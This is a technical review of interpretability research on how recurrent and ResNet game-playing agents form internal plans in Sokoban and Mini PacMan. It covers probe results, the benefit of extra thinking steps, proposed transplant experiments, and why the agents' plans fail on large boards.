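The results on the Cutoff levels fit the idea of deliberate delay less well. The Cambridge agent could solve nearly all of these levels by waiting, and staying where it is carries a penalty of only 0.01, but it pushes the box anyway. If it could reliably tell when it needed time, it should wait on these levels. The levels are hand-made and unlike most of its training data, and the result may not carry over to the FAR.AI agent, which does pace. Still, there is no good evidence that either network decides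 to wait, and the experiments don't support describing pacing as deliberate.

The plan could still explain the benefit of extra time, because accidental wavering would also give it time to settle.

### When these abilities appear in training

If better plans explain the benefit of extra time, an agent should not benefit until it has learned to form plans. Bush and colleagues tested this on 50 snapshots of the Cambridge agent, taken every million steps over the first 50 million of training. For each snapshot, they trained new probes and measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Snapshots with higher probe scores tended to gain more levels, a correlation the team describes as strong.

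For a second, more direct comparison, the team measured how much each snapshot's F1 score rose between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking. Snapshots whose plans improved more during thinking also solved more additional levels as a result of the extra time.

The FAR.AI agent's history is broadly similar. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the weights behind its winner-takes-all mechanism, using the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (*self*) and to the channels for other directions (*cross*):

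(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps.

The measure equals +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2, the approximate values at the end of training. So the weights acquired the right signs at 19 million steps, but the mechanism may have been too weak to matter until later.

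These results are consistent with the explanation, but two abilities can appear together without one depending on the other. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training. The FAR.AI agent already solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels by 100 million steps. Any two measures that rise over the same period will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. For example, if one rises in proportion to training time and the other in proportion to the square of training time, their correlation is about 0.97.

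Each of the 50 snapshots is also a slightly more trained version of the one before, so they are not independent agents. The probe scores may rise partly because the agent's play becomes more predictable.

The measure of benefit also has a weakness. According to an appendix, Bush and colleagues counted the levels that a snapshot failed by default but solved after thinking, without subtracting those that it solved by default but failed after thinking. For the fully trained FAR.AI agent, the same count would give a gain of 6.87 points, while the net gain is 4.64. A snapshot whose choices merely changed at random could gain some levels on this count without improving.

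Later in training, between 100 million and 2 billion steps, the FAR.AI agent's success on medium levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6%, while the benefit of thinking steps on those levels slowly shrank. Better plans could still explain the benefit, because a better agent has fewer unsolved levels left to gain from extra time and may form good plans sooner. But the quality of an agent's plans cannot predict the size of the benefit on its own.

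Comparing levels within one snapshot would be more informative, because training time would be the same for all of them. If better plans explain the gain, then on most levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking time, the decoded route for the first few pushes should change during that time from one that fails to one that works. If many of these levels showed no such change, something else would have to explain why the extra time helped.

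### Tests of whether the gain runs through the plan

A direct test would separate the plan from everything else that changes during thinking. The FAR.AI agent's path channels make this possible. Let p_n be the contents of the 59 path channels, including their cell states, after *n* thinking steps, and let r_n be the contents of the other 37 channels. At the start of an episode, p₀ and r₀ are blank. The network normally computes its first move from p₀ and r₀, or from p₆ and r₆ after six thinking steps. Experimenters could also combine p and r from different runs.

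| Path channels | Other channels | Success on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | r₀ | 76.6% |
| p₆ | r₆ | 81.3% |
| p₆ | r₀ | not measured |
| p₀ | r₆ | not measured |

In the third row, an agent that has had no time to think receives a transplant of the plan it would have formed. In the fourth row, the agent finishes thinking and then has its blank path channels restored. If the path channels account for the whole gain, the transplant should produce 81.3% and the restored version 76.6%. If they account for none of it, the two figures should be reversed.

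Partial results would also be useful. Write S(p, r) for the success rate with a given combination. The total gain splits into two parts:

S(p₆, r₆) − S(p₀, r₀) = [S(p₆, r₆) − S(p₀, r₆)] + [S(p₀, r₆) − S(p₀, r₀)]

The first bracket is the part that disappears when the agent loses its plan, and the second is the part that remains. For example, if the restored version solved 77.6% of levels, 3.7 of the 4.7 points would depend on the path channels and 1.0 would not. The transplant might give a different split if the two groups of channels help only when combined.

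Restoring the path channels only at the end lets the plan influence the other channels during the six thinking steps, so r₆ may contain information from it. Freezing the path channels throughout those steps would prevent this. The other channels would then receive the same plan on every tick, and any remaining benefit would have to come from something other than changes to the plan.

All three procedures combine activations that would not normally occur together, so a drop in performance might come from the disruption this causes. One control would be to transplant path channels from a thinking run on a different level. Another would be to compare transplanting 37 random path channels with transplanting the 37 other channels, as the team did when it removed the channels' memory. The unlabelled channels also contain some information about future moves, so an effect outside the path channels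 could still involve a plan.

The most informative levels would be the 6.87% (about 3,400 of the 50,000 medium levels) that the agent solves only after thinking. Experimenters could also look at the roughly 1,100 that it solves only without thinking. If transplanting the path channels reproduced both the gains and the losses, level by level, general disruption would be a poor explanation.

A successful transplant would not show what the path channels contribute, because they might contain a map of dangerous squares as well as a route. To test whether the route alone is enough, experimenters could decode the moves from p₆ and write only those moves into a blank state, at typical activation strengths. If this helped as much as copying the channels exactly, the benefit would come from the sequence of moves.

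No one appears to have published any of these tests on either agent. In the closest experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote partly finished routes into the FAR.AI agent's starting hidden state, and the network completed them. This shows that the agent can continue a plan it did not begin, so a transplant is feasible. But the experimenters made up the routes for a single level rather than taking them from a thinking run.

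The team's memory test stopped the path channels from carrying information between steps in ordinary play. The team could also repeat this test with and without six thinking steps to see whether extra time still helps an agent that cannot keep its plan from one step to the next.

The Cambridge agent has no catalogue of path channels, but its corridor levels would make the transplant a particularly clear test. Experimenters could save the state after one, two or three thinking steps and copy into a fresh run only the part that the probes read. If the plan explains the benefit, a plan from one thinking step should let the agent solve most levels with corridors of length 6 but few with corridors of length 14, and a plan from three thinking steps should let it solve most levels of both lengths.

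## Where extra time and internal plans come apart

Nobody has run those transplants, but networks and levels that show only one of the two findings provide other clues. Some networks have plans but gain little or nothing from waiting, and some levels stay unsolved however long the agent waits. These cases also show how each kind of evidence can mislead on its own.

### Plans in networks without memory

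A ResNet has no memory, so it does not benefit from extra thinking time or from pacing. If it always takes the highest-scoring move and returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same moves forever.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues decoded future box moves from their nine-block ResNet. They ran it on 1,000 medium training levels and trained a probe on the combined activations from all its blocks, which gave 1,024 numbers per square. The probe's F1 score was 84.5%, and it predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The decoded plan was as good on the first step as on later ones, which makes sense for a network that has to recompute its plan at every step.

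The plan develops within a single pass. Probes trained on one layer at a time improved over the early and middle layers, reaching an F1 score of 63.9%. The combined probe did much better, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. One pass has plenty of room for step-by-step computation because it runs 27 convolutions in a row, three in each of nine blocks. Adding layers would be the closest equivalent to adding thinking time, and the agents without memory that Anokhin and colleagues trained improved as the team added layers.

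The introduction to the FAR.AI paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix reports only decoding results. Bush and colleagues' 24-block ResNet provides better evidence of a causal plan, because edits to its first block reliably steered it onto longer routes. A network with no memory can therefore have a plan that influences its moves.

In that ResNet, box-move probes improved until about the tenth layer and agent-move probes until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to move. In one Sokoban level, the first layer's plan sends both left-hand boxes to the same target, and later layers redirect one of them. The Cambridge agent makes similar corrections from tick to tick.

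If a network cannot carry work from one step to the next, its failure to improve with extra thinking time is not evidence against planning. Guez and colleagues noted that a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within one step, but could not store its progress between steps. Their thinking-time test measures whether a network can store and use such progress, but a network could plan in other ways.

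Decoding has a different weakness, because a probe can score well by predicting bad plans that the network then carries out. The FAR.AI ResNet failed about 40% of the levels used to train its probe, yet the probe scored 84.5%.

### Gains that do not match the plans

The DRC(1,1), with one recurrent layer and one tick per move, has a weaker plan but still benefits from waiting. The FAR.AI team's box-move probe had an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, and predicted the next few pushes well but distant ones less well. As with the larger FAR.AI agent, thinking steps improve its plan, raise its success rate, and remove most of its early cycles. On levels it solved only after waiting, it placed its first three boxes later and its fourth sooner.

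The DRC(1,1) plays like a weaker version of the larger agent, but it makes only one layer computation before its first move. Six thinking steps raise the total to seven, still fewer than the nine that a DRC(3,3) makes without any thinking steps. Much of the DRC(1,1)'s gain from extra thinking time may therefore come from catching up on basic processing. Such a gain shows that a network had not finished its useful computation when it would normally have moved, but not how far ahead it plans.

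(The DRC(1,1) results are also less secure than the others. Its training was unstable, and its learning curve did not match the one that Guez and colleagues published.)

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9) agent whose decoded plan influences its moves and improves during thinking steps, but extra thinking time raises the share of medium levels it solves by only 0.8 percentage points. That is eight levels if the team tested it on 1,000, as it did its main agent. If thinking also changed the result on as large a share of levels as it does for the FAR.AI agent, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

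A plan can therefore improve during a wait without the agent solving many more levels. One reason may be that the F1 score rises when the network fills in later moves that it could have worked out during play. Waiting helps only if it changes a move that the agent would otherwise make too soon.

The DRC(9,1) gained 5.3% with extra thinking time, which is too much to attribute to chance. Its plan is easier to miss because probes decoded box moves reliably only in layers 6 to 8, and agent moves only in layers 8 and 9. Researchers who probed only the first five layers would have seen a large gain and no clear plan, and might have concluded that something other than planning caused the gain.

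| Network | Decoded plan | Do edits change its play? | Thinking-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI ResNet, 9 blocks | Box moves, F1 84.5% | Not reported | Impossible |
| Cambridge ResNet, 24 blocks | Box and agent moves | Yes | Impossible |
| FAR.AI DRC(1,1) | Box moves, F1 72.3% | Not reported | Yes |
| Cambridge DRC(1,9) | Box and agent moves | Yes | 0.8% of medium levels |
| Cambridge DRC(9,1) | Box and agent moves, later layers only | Yes | 5.3% of medium levels |

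All three Cambridge networks in the table have plans that influence their moves, but their gains from extra thinking time range from zero to 5.3%, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of whether a network has a plan. The gain may depend more on how much of the plan is unfinished when the network first has to act.

### A game in which the first probes failed

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Special pills let it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. The team first tried the agent-move label from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode, and found little evidence that the network represented it.

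The team got better results with labels that covered only the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could predict fairly well which squares the agent would visit, but a 3×3 probe was much better at predicting both the squares and the direction of movement. The team was unsure whether the network stores only which squares the agent will visit or also stores directions, spread over neighbouring positions.

The first label probably failed because it did not suit the game. Every open square starts with food on it, so the agent has to visit nearly all of them eventually, and the ghosts can force it to change course. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded paths often lead to a pill or an edible ghost, at varying distances. They suspect that even the 16-step labels only correlate with whatever the network plans with. So a failed probe may mean that researchers looked for the wrong kind of plan.

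These results are preliminary, and the team reports neither edits to this agent's plans nor a thinking-time test. Such a test would be harder to interpret than in Sokoban because the ghosts would keep moving while the agent waited with ordinary no-ops. Experimenters could avoid this by showing the agent the same observation repeatedly, but a long plan would still be less useful because the ghosts may soon make it obsolete.

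### Playing on larger boards

In Sokoban, the clearest cases of extra thinking time failing to help are on boards larger than those the agent trained on. The FAR.AI agent's final layers accept only a 10×10 board, but its recurrent layers can process a board of any size.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers with probes. For each of the four moves, a probe reads the top recurrent layer at every square and predicts whether the agent will make that move next. This works at any square because the network's pooled next-action channels spread its choice across the board's squares. The team combined the outputs for each move using their average, maximum and share of squares with a positive output, then fitted the combination to match the original layers' choices on 3,000 levels.

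The replacement uses 135 learned numbers where the original used about 0.8 million weights. It chose the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels. If every mismatch caused the agent to fail and mismatches were independent, the agent would complete a 30-move solution only about once in 1,800 attempts. The agent does far better, so most mismatches must be harmless, such as a step it can take back.

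The team tested this version on a public collection of Sokoban levels made by various designers.

| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The agent's planning procedure therefore works on some boards and numbers of boxes that were not in its training. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training boards. But the table does not isolate the effect of size, because the levels also differ in difficulty. The agent solved 87% of a set made for children and none of several sets that the researchers themselves found hard.

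The team also tested 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. For most sets, two to four steps helped somewhat and more steps added nothing further. The published gains are slightly inflated because they use the best number of steps for each set. Zero was one of the options, so the reported score could never fall below the score without thinking steps.

### Zig-zag levels and fading paths

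Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the limits of this version with zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but simple, and enlarging the board makes it longer. The agent solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15, which has five lanes. It failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

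Extra time does not fix this failure, possibly because the agent has no real plan, its plan cannot grow that far, or the new output probes choose bad moves on large boards. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a likely cause in the path channels. On a 40×40 version of their backtracking level, activation faded as the path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where kernels strong enough for short distances were sufficient.

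A simple model shows why waiting would not help. Suppose the encoder holds the first square of a path at an activation of 1, and each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next. (The percentage is invented.) The activation *d* squares away is then

0.8^d

It reaches this value after *d* kernel applications and stays there. If values below 0.05 have no effect on the network, the path can extend 13 squares, and applying the kernel more than 13 times does not lengthen it.

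Making the kernels stronger does change the limit. The next table multiplies the 80% by 1.2 and by 1.4, and caps activations at 1.

| Kernel strength | Share passed on | After 5 squares | After 10 squares | After 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| × 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| × 1.4 | 1.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this in the real network. They multiplied by 1.2 the kernels applied to the hidden states of the layer below and of the same layer at the previous tick. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. The original network had solved the backtracking level at 20×20 but failed at 30×30. Activations lasted longer along the path, as the explanation predicts.

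This result makes the other two explanations less likely. The agent solved the larger levels without any change to its training or to how the experimenters read its moves, so the output probes were not the main obstacle. The agent evidently had a usable planning procedure, but its signal was too weak for the distance. A thinking-time test could show only that more passes did not help, whereas examining the activations gave the experimenters an idea of what to change.

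Weak path extension does not fully explain the problem. The team reports that strengthening only the path channels' kernels did not work as well, so other channels may help to sustain long paths. Fading also does not explain why the limit falls between 15×15 and 16×16. A route through five lanes must be much longer than 15 squares, so the agent probably extends its plan as it pushes the boxes.

Stronger scaling can make things worse. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 backtracking level, the plan became stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically at every step. (The main text of the paper credits this factor with solving a 40×40 level, but the appendix credits 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.)

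The simple model suggests why this might happen. In a closed loop of 20 squares, activation that passes on at 0.96 per square falls to 44% of its strength on each circuit, so it dies out. At 1.12, it would grow almost tenfold per circuit until it reached the cap. A mistaken path could then sustain itself, and the negative signals that normally remove dead ends might be too weak to clear it. The original kernels may therefore balance keeping good paths against removing bad ones, at a level that training set for small boards.

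### Levels won or lost after long waits

Even short waits make the FAR.AI agent fail a few levels that it would otherwise solve. Long waits have more puzzling effects. In the public collection, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found one level that the agent solves with 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. It solves another only with 32 or more, and a third only with 128.

A wait of 128 steps adds 1,152 layer computations before the first move. A path should need far fewer to cross any of these boards, so slow path growth alone is unlikely to explain the third level. The network may have had to build and remove several mistaken paths first. In the backtracking example, replacing one bad branch took about twelve ticks, and the wait provides 384.

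In the lost level, extra time may instead have replaced a good route with a bad one, because the winner-takes-all mechanism enlarges small differences between directions and could eventually amplify a slight bias. The network would also rarely have seen exactly the same board for 32 steps in a row during training, so its state could drift into patterns that training never corrected.

Neither explanation has direct support, because the FAR.AI team has not published the decoded plans for these levels. The levels are also individual examples from more than a thousand, so a few changes in either direction could be due to chance.

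The results also don't show that the agent crosses a fixed threshold. The team didn't test waits between 16 and 32 steps or between 64 and 128. If the plan keeps switching between two routes, the agent might solve a level after waiting 20 steps, fail after 32 and solve it again after 40. Testing every waiting time and decoding the path channels at each tick would show whether the plan keeps switching or changes only once. Experimenters could then copy the path channels from a successful wait into a failed one, just before the first move, to see whether the agent solves the level.
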